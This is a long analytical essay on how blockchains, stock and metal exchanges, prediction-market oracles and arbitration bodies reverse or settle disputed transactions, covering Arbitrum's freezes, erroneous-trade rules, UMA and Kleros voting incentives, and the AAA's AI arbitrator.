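Thieves stole $292 million from Kelp DAO on 18 April 2026 and moved 30,766 ether, worth about $71 million, to Arbitrum. Arbitrum's Security Council froze the ether late on 20 April, Eastern Time, and The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit* (2026) reported it soon after midnight. Arbitrum's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026) explains that the council replaced the contract on Ethereum that passes messages to Arbitrum with a version that let it send messages in anyone's name. The council then sent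 an order in the thieves' name to move the ether to an address from which only a governance vote could release it, and restored the original contract. All of this happened in a single step, so nobody else could use the altered contract.

Most of the replies on Arbitrum's forum were grateful, but several asked for rules. One member wanted to know when the council may act, whether the authorities must ask first and what prevents abuse. Another, Robby Greenfield, supported the freeze but pointed out that the ability to impersonate any address was not limited to recovering stolen money. A third praised the council for acting within a narrow scope. The council did act narrowly, but Greenfield was right that its power is broader, since people who can replace the core contracts can also replace the limits.

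A freeze also gives courts someone they can give orders to. On 1 May a federal court in New York barred Arbitrum DAO from moving the ether. Unchained reports that the order was for families with three unpaid terrorism judgments against North Korea, worth more than $877 million before interest. The families argued that North Korean hackers had carried out the theft, so the ether was North Korean property that creditors could claim. Aave's company answered that the attribution was unproven and that "a thief does not own what he steals", as quoted in The Block's *Aave fights court-ordered $73 million ETH freeze* (2026).

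The token holders approved the release of the ether while the order still blocked it. On 8 May Judge Margaret Garnett allowed an on-chain vote and a transfer to Aave's company, but the ether would remain under restraint there, according to yyctrader's *Court Greenlights Arbitrum DAO Vote to Move $71M in Recovered Kelp ETH*. So the council had taken the money from the thieves but could not promise it to their victims. Other DeFi companies had set up a relief fund, DeFi United, which had raised more than $300 million by the end of April, according to Travers Smith's *DeFi exploits, on-chain interventions, and the private key* (2026). Kelp DAO and Aave could start resuming operations while the frozen ether was still under restraint.

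Six months later, at 8:08 p.m. Eastern Time on 29 October, the council used the same method on some of the assets stolen from Binance. This was about four hours after the theft, a much faster response than in April. *Arbitrum's $30M Recovery Exposes Centralization Risks* (Brooks, 2026) links this second use to renewed questions about who controls changes to the network.

On 5 November, Binance asked the token holders to return the assets, and it expected the procedure to take about 49 days. Three of its companies offered to cover, without limit, any legal costs of the Arbitrum Foundation, the developer Offchain Labs and the council members. Under the proposal, the process halts if a court forbids the transfer. These precautions are sensible after the fight in New York. CoinLab's *Arbitrum DAO vote to give Binance 8,426 ETH, 74.6M ARB hits quorum* (2026) reports that holders had cast 160.6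 million ARB in favour by 2 December, more than the 150 million required. Voting was due to close on 4 December, and nothing could move for at least 18 days after that.

### How many chains could do the same

Other blockchains besides Arbitrum have such a power. After the freeze on Sui, Bybit's security team examined 166 blockchains and concluded that 16 could already block an address and another 19 could do so with fairly small changes. An AI model searched the code, and analysts checked its findings by hand.

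The model wrongly reported that Symbol, one of the chains, could freeze funds. It had only found a feature that lets users refuse tokens from particular senders. It also cleared a chain called Plume because nobody had given it the second repository, which contained the relevant code. VeChain disputes that its powers are hidden, and Bybit's report itself notes that VeChain has a public blocklist, which names 469 addresses linked to a theft in 2019. Sui's lists are private, so "hidden" describes them better.

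The survey understates how many chains could intervene, because Bybit looked for features in existing code. Bybit reviewed Flow and put it in neither group, but Flow's validators restricted more than a thousand addresses after an emergency upgrade. Arbitrum was among the 19 chains that might gain the ability later, and its council has since frozen assets twice by briefly replacing a contract. Ethereum is also in neither group, although its users carried out the best-known reversal. A chain can freeze an account if its operators can agree on new software, so users need to know how easily the operators agree as well as what the current code contains.

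### Procedure, scope and the habit of intervening

Comparing chains that reversed exploits with chains that refused is unfair to those that refused, because people mostly intervened where they expected to succeed. The DAO's ether was locked, and Sui's validators had trapped most of the funds stolen from Cetus before anybody voted. The ether stolen from Bybit, by contrast, was moving freely. If the chains that reversed kept their users' trust, it may be partly because they had easier cases. The chains also differ in size, age and purpose, and seven interventions are too few to adjust for that.

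Still, no chain in the group suffered a collapse that can be attributed to its reversal rather than to the exploit. This is enough to reject the claim that a single reversal always destroys confidence, but a reversal may still reduce confidence by a smaller amount that nobody has measured.

The cases are more informative about procedure. On Sui, Gnosis Chain and Arbitrum, a small group froze the assets quickly and a larger one decided more slowly who should get them. The delay gives people with competing claims time to object. If Arbitrum's council had sent the ether straight to Kelp DAO's users in April, the families with judgments against North Korea would have had much less to argue over. Whether that would have been better depends on whose claim was stronger, which a council is badly placed to judge in an emergency.

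The way people make the first reversal also seems to affect how soon they make another. Ethereum had no standing power to reuse after 2016, and anyone who wanted another fork would have had to persuade developers, miners and exchanges again. Arbitrum's council needed nine signatures and could reuse a method it had already tested. With only two examples, this could be a coincidence, and the second Arbitrum freeze was at least as justified as the first. But it fits the worry that a convenient power gets used more often, and it suggests judging a council's restraint by the weakest case in which it acts, since its response to an obvious theft is little evidence of restraint.

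After the Balancer exploit, StakeWise's seven keyholders recovered the money by destroying and reissuing the stolen tokens. The team then took the unusual step of opening a vote on giving up that power. Elem and Talmon see this, along with the Sui Foundation's abstention, as part of what makes an intervention legitimate. Giving up the power would reassure users who fear the keyholders, but it would leave the next victims with nobody to ask for help.

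## How trading venues cancel mistaken trades

Stock markets have had written rules for decades on cancelling trades, so they are a better test than blockchains of whether reversal can be predictable. Their cases are usually mistakes rather than exploits. A broker types an extra zero, or a faulty program keeps repeating an order, and the other side gets an unusually good price. The venue has to decide quickly whether the trade stands, because both parties may already be making further trades that depend on it.

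### A clearly erroneous rule, step by step

American exchanges have nearly identical rules for cancelling "clearly erroneous" trades. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates brokers, applies its own version to trades made outside the exchanges. That version, *11892. Clearly Erroneous Transactions in Exchange-Listed Securities*, dates from 1990 and has had more than thirty amendments.

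The reviewer starts with a reference price, normally the stock's last traded price before the disputed trade. The reviewer then compares the difference between the disputed price and the reference price with a published threshold.

| Reference price or event | 9:30 a.m. to 4 p.m. | Outside those hours |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $25 | 10% | 20% |
| Above $25 and up to $50 | 5% | 10% |
| Above $50 | 3% | 6% |
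| Five to 19 securities within five minutes | 10% | 10% |
| Twenty or more securities within five minutes | 30% | 30% |

A broker who wants an exchange to cancel a trade normally has 30 minutes to ask. At FINRA, an officer can open a review without a request. The officer generally acts within 30 minutes of learning about the trade, but in extraordinary circumstances has until trading starts the next day. If fewer than five securities are involved, the officer may also consider factors such as a system failure or recent news about the company. The losing party can appeal, unless FINRA made the ruling jointly with an exchange.

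Suppose a stock last traded at $40. At 8 a.m. a buyer mistakenly orders 1,000 shares at any price, and a seller fills the order at $44. The difference is

(44 − 40)/40 = 10%,

which reaches the threshold for that hour. The officer cancels the trade, so the buyer gets back $44,000 and the seller gets back the shares. If the seller had asked for $43.99, the difference would have been 9.975% and the trade would normally have stood. The seller would have kept $3,990 more than the shares were worth at the last price. Asking for one more cent per share costs the seller that entire gain.

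The thresholds also jump between price classes. Before the market opens, a purchase at $29 stands if the stock last traded at $25.00, because the limit is $30. If it last traded at $25.01, the limit is about $27.51, so the officer cancels the purchase.

### Price bands

Price bands now block badly mispriced trades in most stocks during the trading day. Under the Limit Up-Limit Down plan, which exchanges began using in 2013, nobody may trade a stock too far from its average price over the previous five minutes. For a large company's stock, the limit is usually 5% either way. If the average is $40, trades can take place only between $38 and $42, so a mistaken order at $44 goes unfilled. If the market stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, the stock's main exchange pauses trading for five minutes.

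The numerical thresholds began as a pilot in September 2010, and FINRA (2022) proposed making them permanent. Under the permanent rule, which took effect in October 2022, most daytime trades in stocks with price bands are no longer subject to review. FINRA can still cancel a trade if the bands were unavailable, if a firm's technical fault caused the trade to occur outside them, or if it took place during an official halt. Anyone who buys at $41.90 in the example therefore knows immediately that the purchase will almost certainly stand.

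Preventing a trade is less disruptive than undoing one, because nobody has yet relied on it. But the bands also block trades that both sides want. If news makes a $40 stock worth $50, willing buyers and sellers have to wait while the bands move or trading pauses.

### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

Exchanges adopted these thresholds after the afternoon of 6 May 2010, when they had to choose one in a hurry. The Dow Jones index of 30 large American companies lost more than 5% in five minutes, then recovered most of that within another two. Some stocks had no serious buyers left. Market-makers had met their duty to quote prices with "stub quotes", offers to buy at one cent or sell at about $100,000 that they never expected anyone to accept. Automatic orders to sell at any price traded against these quotes, and shares of the consulting firm Accenture fell from about $30 to one cent in seven seconds.

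After the market closed on May 6, 2010, officials from the exchanges agreed to cancel every trade made between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m. at a price at least 60% above or below the last price before 2:40. Mary Schapiro (2010), then chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the main American stock market regulator, told Congress about the decision five days later in *Testimony Concerning the Severe Market Disruption on May 6, 2010*. Bloomberg Law's *Clearly Erroneous Trades, Circuit Breakers, and Related Developments* gives the final count as 20,761 cancelled trades in 326 securities.

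CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a joint report by the futures and securities regulators, groups trades in exchange-traded funds, whose shares trade like ordinary stocks, by how far they were below the 2:40 price. About 11,000 trades were at least 60% below it and were cancelled, including more than 9,000 that were at least 90% below. Another 21,661 were between 10% and 60% below and were not cancelled. Raising the cut-off from 60% to 80% would have left only 1,263 of the cancelled trades in place, while lowering it to 30% would have cancelled another 4,340. In the 1,148 trades that were 50% to 60% below, which were not cancelled, sellers received about $7.7 million for shares worth at least $15 million at 2:40.

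Sellers whose trades narrowly missed the cutoff for cancellation were unlucky, but choosing the cutoff afterwards also hurt people who had bought during the crash. Suppose a firm bought 1,000 shares of a $40 stock at $15 and resold them a minute later at $30, expecting a profit of $15,000. The exchanges cancelled the purchase because it was 62.5% below the reference price, but let the sale stand because it was only 25% below. The firm now owed 1,000 shares it did not have, and buying them at $40 after the recovery turned the profit into a loss of $10,000.

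A firm that foresees this risk has good reason to stop buying just when sellers most need buyers. The two regulators' final report, published that September, listed possible cancellations among the risks that firms weighed when deciding whether to keep trading that afternoon. Many firms withdrew, but they also worried about faulty data and their own losses, so nobody can say how much of the crash was caused by fear of cancellation.

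Traders in stock index futures had more certainty, because their exchange, CME, had a "no bust" range within which it would not cancel trades. When further automatic selling threatened to push the price of the main contract outside that range, CME's system paused trading for five seconds. The price then recovered.

The preliminary report called for exchanges to handle future errors through "a transparent process with objective standards". The new thresholds were in force by the autumn.

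### Knight Capital and the refusal to stretch the rule

A hard test of the new rule came on 1 August 2012, when the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a technician had failed to copy new software to one of eight servers. On that server, some customer orders that morning activated an old program that Knight had stopped using in 2003. A later change had disconnected the program from the count of shares already bought or sold, so it kept sending orders after the customers' orders had been filled.

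Knight was trying to fill 212 small orders, but its program made about 4 million trades in 154 stocks. The firm ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold another $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. An internal system had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them.

Because the fault affected more than 20 stocks, the 30% threshold applied. HPPR's *Sharp Swings in Stocks Renew Concerns About Computer Trading* (2012) reports that the New York Stock Exchange cancelled trades in only six stocks, where prices were at least 30% away from the opening price. Mondo Visione's *Knight Capital Trading Malfunction Spooks Trading on New York Stock Exchange* puts the cut-off for the small company Wizzard Software at $4.68, which implies an opening price of $3.60. The exchange therefore cancelled purchases at $14 but let a purchase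 at $4.67 stand, although the buyer had overpaid by almost 30%.

This threshold gives less relief for a widespread mistake than for a narrow one. If the program had gone wrong in a single $20 stock, trades only 10% from the reference price could have qualified for cancellation. The SEC counted 37 stocks in which Knight did over half the trading and prices moved more than 10%, so exchanges would have cancelled many more trades under a 10% threshold. The threshold is higher for widespread mistakes because millions of trades across the market lead to many more later trades that would be hard to unwind. FINRA accordingly recognises in its rule that large events may need "immediate finality".

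The regulators had strong reasons to help, because Knight handled about a tenth of American share trading and its failure could have hurt others. But Schapiro later said the exchanges would not go beyond the rule, and that there was no good reason to "socialize the losses" from Knight's mistakes (quoted in Financial Planning's *Schapiro*). Knight's shareholders lost about 70% of their stake, and other financial firms rescued the company. The accident led trading firms to ask what would happen to them in the same position, and the industry proposed "kill switches" to cut off a malfunctioning program.

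Setting a number in advance made the promise easier to keep. A rescue still looked attractive once the money was gone, which is the time inconsistency that Kydland and Prescott described, but officials would have had to break a published rule to provide one. The exchanges had no such number on the day of the Flash Crash.

### The London Metal Exchange cancels a morning

Other venues reserve a power to cancel trades without specifying how far a price must move. The London Metal Exchange (LME) used such a power in March 2022, when a rapid rise in the price of nickel threatened traders who had bet on a fall. The price rose by 69% on 7 March and more than doubled early the next morning. Freshfields' *The English Court of Appeal upholds dismissal of LME nickel crisis claims* records that the LME suspended trading at 8:15 and announced at 12:15 that it was cancelling that morning's trades, worth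 about $12 billion.

Buyers and sellers had agreed to these prices without any typing errors, and the sellers expected to keep their profits. But traders have to deposit more money as their losses grow, and the LME's clearing house would have had to demand nearly $20 billion more from those with losing positions. The LME feared that several firms would fail to pay and bring down others.

The hedge fund Elliott had sold nickel that morning and claimed $456 million in lost profits, according to Stephenson Harwood's *Court of Appeal finds for London Metal Exchange*. It sued together with the trading firm Jane Street, which claimed about $15 million. The High Court ruled against both in November 2023, and the Court of Appeal dismissed Elliott's appeal in October 2024. City AM's *Elliott’s appeal over London Metal Exchange nickel shutdown dismissed* reports that the judges found the law required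 the LME to have a power to cancel trades after extreme price movements. The Supreme Court refused to hear the case in January 2025, almost three years after the trades.

Quoine had promised that filled orders were irreversible, but the LME's rules gave the exchange a broad power to cancel trades. In this kind of case, judges ask whether a decision was lawful and rational, not whether they would have made the same one. The power therefore gave the exchange legal certainty, but someone selling nickel at six that morning could not have told from the rules whether the sale would stand.

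The LME was also partly responsible for the prices of the trades it cancelled. In March 2025 Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) fined it £9.2 million, reduced from £13.2 million because it settled early (FCA, *Final Notice*, 2025). It was the regulator's first enforcement action against a British investment exchange. Only fairly junior operations staff were on duty during Asian trading hours. They did not alert senior managers to the price rises, and the FCA found that they accommodated the rises, "even disabling the price bands" (quoted in FOW, 2025). The FCA concluded that this let the price rise much faster than it otherwise could have. An exchange can therefore be entitled to cancel trades that its own mistakes helped to cause, and the fine does not compensate the sellers who lost their profits.

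### Hyperliquid settles a market at its own price

The people who decide whether to cancel trades may also have money at stake. Hyperliquid is an exchange for perpetual futures that runs on its own blockchain. On 26 March 2025, a trader had bet about $4 million that the price of JELLY, a rarely traded token, would fall, and had used other accounts to bet that it would rise. The trader then withdrew collateral from the first account. The exchange's software closed that account and passed its losing bet to a vault that users had funded. Meanwhile, heavy buying on other markets pushed JELLY up more than fourfold, and the vault faced a loss of over $10 million.

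Hyperliquid's validators voted to remove JELLY and settled every position at $0.0095, roughly the price at which the trader had bet on a fall. The vault finished with a profit of about $700,000. A user who had bet on a rise in a million tokens at 2 cents, with the outside price at 4 cents, would have gone from a gain of $20,000 to a loss of $10,500. The foundation behind Hyperliquid promised to compensate users except those it had flagged.

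A rule for cancelling clearly erroneous trades would not have covered the JELLY trades, because people really were buying the token at the higher prices. The problem, as at Mango Markets, was that one person could build a position far too large for the token's market. Hyperliquid later announced tighter caps on total positions, which address it without anyone having to choose a settlement price. The validators may have prevented a theft from the vault's depositors, but they chose a price that turned the vault's loss into a profit. An outside officer applying a published formula would have been easier to trust.

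### Trading just inside the threshold

Honest traders can use a known threshold to tell which trades will stand, but so can traders who look for others' mistakes. If exchanges cancel trades priced 10% or more away from the reference price, such a trader profits most by quoting just under 10% away. Any such rule would have cancelled trades at B2C2's fallback price, which was about 250 times the market rate. But a program with a fallback price 9% above the market could have kept its trades and collected that margin every time another trader's system broke down.

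Keeping the threshold secret would make this less profitable. Suppose it is equally likely to be anywhere from 5% to 15%. A quote x percent from the reference price, within that range, survives with probability (15 − x)/10, so its expected profit is

x(15 − x)/10.

The expected profit peaks at about 5.6%, when x = 7.5, compared with almost 10% under the known threshold. But an honest firm that buys 8% below the reference price now faces a 30% chance of cancellation, perhaps after it has resold the shares. The same danger gave firms a reason to stop trading in the Flash Crash. Uncertainty reduces the profit from other people's mistakes by making everyone's trades less reliable, and firms that supply prices in a crisis may suffer most.

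CME can adjust a mistaken trade's price to the edge of the permitted range instead of cancelling the trade. In the earlier example, the seller who charged $44 would keep the sale at about $43.99. This protects anyone who has already resold the shares, and the seller no longer loses the whole sale by charging one cent too much. The seller still keeps a gain of nearly 10%. Reducing that gain requires a narrower range, which would exclude more of the trades that people make on purpose in a volatile market.

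## Handing the dispute itself to an algorithm

A stock exchange can cancel a trade by formula because a computer can measure how far its price is from the last one. Disputes over exploits often depend on something harder to measure, such as how the builders of a lending service meant people to use it. Some designers have tried to automate this judgement too. Everyone agrees beforehand to accept the verdict of either a program that pays strangers to vote or a language model that reads the evidence. But people can exploit an automated judge as well as an automated market, and those who agreed to accept its verdict must then decide whether to honour it or undo it.

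### How UMA settles a bet

The best-known automated judge of this kind settles bets on Polymarket, a prediction market where people trade shares in possible answers to questions about the future. A share pays $1 if its answer is right and nothing if it is wrong. In 2022 Polymarket began sending disputed answers to UMA, a system in which holders of a token, also called UMA, vote on what happened. Polymarket describes the procedure, and UMA's documents add the details of the vote.

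1. After the event, anyone can propose an answer by posting a bond, typically $750. If nobody objects within two hours, the answer is final, and the proposer gets the bond back with a reward.
2. Anyone who disagrees can post an equal bond within those two hours. The first such dispute starts a new round with a new proposal.
3. A second dispute sends the question to UMA's token holders, who debate it online for a day or two.
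4. The holders vote in proportion to the tokens they have deposited. For 24 hours each voter submits only a cryptographic fingerprint of their answer, and in the next 24 hours they reveal the answer itself, so nobody can copy a vote while voting is open.
5. An answer originally needed a simple majority. UMA later raised this to 65%, and a vote that falls short goes to another round.

OpenZeppelin (2022), a security firm that audited UMA's code, explains that voters who choose the losing answer, or do not vote, forfeit part of their deposit to those who chose the winning one. UMA initially set this penalty at 0.1% of the deposit for each wrong or missed vote. A vote counts as wrong if it goes against the majority, since the program has no other way to check which answer is true.

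### The price of a false answer

UMA concedes that anyone can corrupt an oracle if they pay enough. It tries to make corruption unprofitable by requiring that 51% of the tokens cost more than an attacker could gain from the bets the vote decides.

Suppose honest voters hold h tokens, an attacker holds a, and an answer needs a share θ of the votes. The attacker wins if a/(a + h) ≥ θ, which means

a ≥ θh/(1 − θ).

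UMA's *DVM 2.0 FAQ* says that voters used 18 to 20 million tokens in an average vote before an upgrade in 2023. If honest voters use 20 million tokens, an attacker needs just over 20 million under a simple majority and about 37 million under the 65% rule. Devor (2026), in *Polymarket’s Most Contentious Debates Are Being Decided by Anonymous Crypto Votes*, gives a price of about $0.51 per token, so the attack would cost about $10 million under a simple majority and $19 million under the 65% rule. Buying that many tokens would push up the price, because all UMA tokens were worth only about $46 million.

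The higher threshold made a false answer more expensive but a delay cheaper, because anyone with more than 35% of the votes can now prevent a result. Against 20 million honest tokens, that takes about 10.8 million tokens, or $5.5 million.

UMA's condition also overstates what an attack costs, because the attacker still owns the tokens afterwards. Someone who buys N shares in the false answer at a price of p gains N(1 − p) if that answer wins. If the tokens then lose a fraction f of their value, the attack pays when

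N(1 − p) > f × (price paid for the tokens),

leaving aside the small penalty. If the token collapses completely, f is 1 and the attacker needs to win more than $19 million. If it falls by 10%, $1.9 million is enough. Large holders who bought their tokens years ago do not even have to raise the money. And one majority can swing every dispute in the same voting round, so the gains from all of them count together.

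OpenZeppelin (2020) described an early version of UMA that would use fees from users to buy back tokens and support their price whenever corruption would otherwise be profitable. By 2026, the bets had far outgrown the token's market value. *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* (Dina, 2026) describes a disputed market on whether the United States and Iran had agreed to a "permanent" end to hostilities. That market was more than seven times as large as UMA's market value in May. Figures like this usually count every resale of a share, so the sum that a vote could move is smaller. An attacker's profit is also limited by how many shares other traders will sell to them.

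### Two disputed votes, one refund

In March 2025, Polymarket users had bet about $7 million on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal proposed by Donald Trump. The two sides had reached no agreement, and Polymarket had published a clarification that it was too early to settle the market. "Yes" won anyway, with the support of one token holder who cast roughly a quarter of the votes. Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution; refuses refunds* quotes Polymarket's admission that the market "resolved against the expectations of our users and our clarification". Polymarket refused refunds on the grounds that "this wasn't a market failure".

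A large holder with a quarter of the votes cannot win alone, but if the holder is known to favour "Yes", that side looks safer to other voters. Those voters lose tokens for being in the minority, so they have a reason to join the side they expect to win. The penalty is meant to punish careless voting, but it can also punish voters who are right when most others are wrong.

Polymarket had treated an earlier vote differently. In June 2024 UMA's voters decided that the evidence did not show that Trump's son Barron had helped create a token called DJT. According to *Polymarket Says It's 'Conclusive' Barron Trump Was Involved in $DJT* (2024), Polymarket announced that he had been involved "in some way", gave no evidence, and said it would refund people who had bet on "Yes". DL News' *Polymarket slams vote on Barron Trump, DJT token* quotes UMA's founder, Hart Lambur, defending "No" as "the least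 bad answer in a difficult situation".

The case for a refund was stronger in 2025, because Polymarket's own clarification before the vote had indicated the opposite result. But the Ukraine market was several times larger than the one on DJT, which had attracted a little over $1 million, so refunds would have cost more, though Polymarket did not give cost as its reason. A trader who remembered the 2024 refund could reasonably have expected another, and the procedure had no rule for when Polymarket would pay.

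### The power to clarify the question

A platform can also influence the result by adding a note on how to interpret the market's question, as Polymarket did in the dispute over Strategy, a company that holds large amounts of bitcoin. The market asked whether Strategy would sell any bitcoin by 31 May 2026. On 1 June the company disclosed that it had sold 32 bitcoin, worth about $2.5 million, between 26 and 31 May. "Yes" holders thought they had won. The same day, Polymarket added a note that confirmation after the deadline did not count. The Block's *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026) reports that 98.6% of the voting power then supported "No".

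A trader who claimed to have lost $500,000 argued that the voters had no choice, because UMA has to apply Polymarket's rules as written, including the new clarification. If so, the vote was final, but Polymarket had already decided the case. Polymarket's documentation says that a clarification cannot change the "fundamental intent" of a question, but no independent party checks this, and voters who object risk losing part of their deposits. The Ukraine vote shows that voters can disregard a clarification, so traders cannot rely on them to follow Polymarket or to restrain it.

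The power to clarify works as a power to override, with vague limits. Polymarket can use it after people have bet and, as here, after the event itself. The Defiant's *Traders Sue Polymarket, CEO Coplan Over Strategy Market Decision* (2026) reports that two traders sued in New York in July for breach of contract and unjust enrichment, among other claims. They say the designated source for the answer was Strategy's filing, which gave the dates of the sale.

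Other exchanges settle markets without a token vote. The Defiant's *$60M Polymarket Dispute Over Strategy's May Bitcoin Sale* (2026) contrasts Polymarket with Kalshi, which settles disputes itself under rules filed with an American regulator, and with Hyperliquid, whose validators run software that reads a news feed and settles each market with no dispute period. Such software would not have resolved the ambiguity in the Strategy market. It would always return "Yes" if programmed to check for a sale dated by 31 May, and always "No" if programmed to check for an announcement by that date. Somebody has to choose between these tests before betting starts, so Galaxy Research, the research arm of a crypto investment firm, proposed fixing the criteria when a market opens.

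### Voters who have placed bets

UMA's voters may vote on disputes in which they have money at stake, whereas judges normally step aside from such cases. *Polymarket's Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* (Chepkova, 2026) recounts that in May 2026 the Wall Street Journal linked at least 60% of active voters to Polymarket accounts. Having an account is not in itself a conflict of interest, so the more serious finding is that in about one dispute in five, at least one voter had a direct stake in the answer, although a single small voter might not have affected the result.

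The penalty is far too small to discourage such voters. At $0.51 per token, someone who deposits a million tokens has staked $510,000 but loses only about $510 for voting with the minority. A bet that would pay $10,000 easily outweighs that loss. One prominent voter, known as Scout, admitted to voting on markets in which he held positions. He told the Journal that the alternative to traders with a conflict of interest was "morons with no conflict of interest". He has a point about knowledge, because people who bet on a question have usually studied it. Courts deal with the same problem by letting people with a stake in the case testify and having others decide it.

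Voting power is concentrated as well. The Journal found that the ten largest wallets held more than half of it in most disputes. CryptoRank, relaying a Bloomberg analysis of more than 6,400 voting addresses, reports that nine wallets held half the voting power and had won nearly every dispute they took part in. People who hold half the votes will usually win when they agree, so this record is only weak evidence that they were right.

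Polymarket's reply is that only about 0.2% of its markets reach a vote. UMA's *The Economics of Truth* (2025) similarly reports that 98.6% of proposed answers go undisputed. Most questions, such as who won a football match, are evidently easy. But an undisputed answer may still be wrong. Suppose a trader holds 200 shares in what he believes is the right answer, and would win a final vote with probability q. Leaving aside any reward for a successful challenge, disputing pays only if

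200q > 750(1 − q),

or q above 79%. A trader who expects a few large wallets to decide the vote may not bother, so distrust of the vote can itself keep the number of disputes low. The share of markets also leaves out their size, and a dispute is more worthwhile when more money is at stake.

### Kleros and a bribe that costs nothing

Kleros, another blockchain court, uses small juries instead of a vote open to every token holder. People who want to serve deposit tokens, and software draws jurors at random, with better odds for those who deposit more. The jurors read the evidence and vote. Jurors in the majority receive a fee and part of the minority's deposits. The party that loses the case can pay to appeal to a larger jury.

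Kleros relies on Schelling's observation that people can often coordinate without talking by choosing whatever answer seems most obvious to everyone. Two strangers who must meet in New York but cannot arrange a place beforehand may both try the main railway station. Jurors who want to match each other should likewise choose the truth, because it is the easiest answer for each of them to find independently. This works less well if another answer is more obvious than the truth, or if the evidence is so technical that each juror expects the others to misread it.

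It also allows an unusual bribe. Buterin described it in 2015 as the "P + epsilon" attack, where P is the juror's normal payment and epsilon a small extra amount. Suppose a buyer falsely claims that a supplier never delivered a part. Each juror earns $50 for voting with the majority and nothing otherwise. The buyer sets up a smart contract that will pay $51 to any juror who votes for the buyer and ends up in the minority. A juror then faces these payments:

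| The juror's vote | Most others favour the supplier | Most others favour the buyer |
|---|---|---|
| For the supplier | $50 | $0 |
| For the buyer, without the bribe | $0 | $50 |
| For the buyer, with the bribe | $51 | $50 |

Whatever the others do, a juror who cares only about these payments does better by voting for the buyer. If all the jurors reason this way, the buyer wins unanimously and owes nothing, because the contract pays only jurors who lose. With 31 jurors, at most 15 can be in the minority, so the buyer has to lock up $765, which the buyer gets back after winning.

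The attack depends on the kind of visible commitment that defenders of finality admire. The contract commits the buyer to pay, so jurors do not have to trust a dishonest person. A secret ballot does not stop the attack if the votes become public afterwards, because the contract can wait until then to pay. UMA lists a variation of the attack among its known issues.

Appeals force the buyer to repeat the offer to larger juries with larger deposits, but the buyer gets each deposit back if the bribe works. The supplier could also promise $51 to jurors who vote for the supplier and lose. Voting for the buyer would then no longer be better in every case, but an honest supplier would have to tie up money to defend a correct claim. The best protection is a group of jurors who will not vote for a lie for a bribe of this size, so Kleros depends partly on the honesty that its payments were supposed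 to replace. If 19 of the 31 jurors vote honestly and the other 12 accept the offer, the buyer loses the case and owes $612.

Ordinary courts can still give such a verdict legal force if a person adopts it. In a Mexican dispute over unpaid rent, a human arbitrator put the question to Kleros jurors and wrote their answer into his award, which a court enforced in 2021.

### An AI arbitrator with a human signature

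Arbitration is a private alternative to a lawsuit. Both sides agree to accept an arbitrator's decision, called an award, and courts enforce it without rehearing the case. The American Arbitration Association (AAA), a non-profit organisation that has run such cases since 1926, introduced an AI arbitrator in November 2025. It began with two-party construction disputes that need only documents, not a hearing, and both parties must opt in. According to the association's *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025), developers trained it on the association's past construction awards and refined it with expert-labelled examples.

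The system first summarises each side's claims and evidence, and the parties correct its summaries. It then analyses the main issues and drafts an award. A human arbitrator reviews the analysis and the draft, changes what seems wrong, and issues the final decision. The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* claims savings of 35–45% in cost and 20–25% in time. The association had earlier estimated a larger time saving of at least 40%, with cases taking 30 to 45 days instead of 60 to 75, according to Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026).

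The parties never see the AI's draft award or its analysis of the main issues, so they cannot tell how much the arbitrator changed. If the AI reaches the wrong result in 6% of cases, and the arbitrator catches half of these without introducing new mistakes, the parties face an error rate of 3%. If the arbitrator simply signs the draft, the rate is 6%, but the awards look the same from outside. Publishing how often arbitrators reverse the draft would help, though a low reversal rate could mean either that the drafts are good or that the arbitrators defer to them.

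### A judge that both sides can rehearse with

An automated judge could be more consistent than a human one, who may be tired or dislike a lawyer, but early language models were not. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2023), Zheng, Chiang and colleagues had GPT-4 choose the better of two answers, then choose again with the order swapped. GPT-4 gave the same verdict only about 65% of the time. Current models are far more capable, so that figure is weak evidence about them. Anyone who plans to accept a model's rulings needs to run the same test on the model that will decide the case, using real disputes and presenting the claimant's and respondent's papers in both orders.

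Even a model that always gives the same ruling on the same papers would create a problem, because a party with access to it could try a hundred versions of its argument and submit the one that works best. The AAA already sells something close to this kind of rehearsal. Its Resolution Simulator, which runs on the same technology as its AI arbitrator, lets lawyers see how an arbitrator might analyse a dispute before they file it. This can help people settle hopeless claims early, but it also gives a party that can afford many attempts an advantage over one that writes a single honest statement.

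Randomness would weaken this tactic, because a version that won by luck in rehearsal might lose in the actual dispute. But two identical cases could then end differently, which people hoped to avoid by using a machine. Stock exchanges face a similar choice between a known cancellation threshold, which traders can exploit, and a secret one, which leaves honest traders unsure whether their trades will stand. A human reviewer helps here, regardless of legal skill, because nobody can run a hundred private trials on that person.

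### Whether American courts would enforce a machine's award

In December 2025 a federal court in California dismissed *LaPaglia v. Valve*, an early challenge to an arbitrator's alleged use of AI, without ruling on that use. A man who had lost a consumer arbitration against the video game company Valve had asked the court to set the award aside. He alleged that the arbitrator had used ChatGPT to decide the case and had merged claims without consent. The court lacked jurisdiction because the case raised no question of federal law and the sum was below the $75,000 that federal courts require in disputes between citizens of different states. Even if the court had ruled on the challenge, the ruling would have concerned a human who allegedly relied on AI, not an award with no human behind it.

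Evans (2026), in *The Silicon Arbiter*, argues that courts cannot confirm a purely automated award under the Federal Arbitration Act of 1925. Confirmation turns an award into a court judgment, which the winner can use to collect the money. Evans reasons that courts give the words of a statute the ordinary meaning they had when Congress passed it, and in 1925 an "arbitrator" was a person. The grounds for setting an award aside include corruption, partiality and misconduct, which also assume a human being. Evans infers that parties cannot agree to a wider definition of "arbitrator" either, because the Supreme Court did not let parties add to the Act's grounds for review in *Hall Street v. Mattel* (2008).

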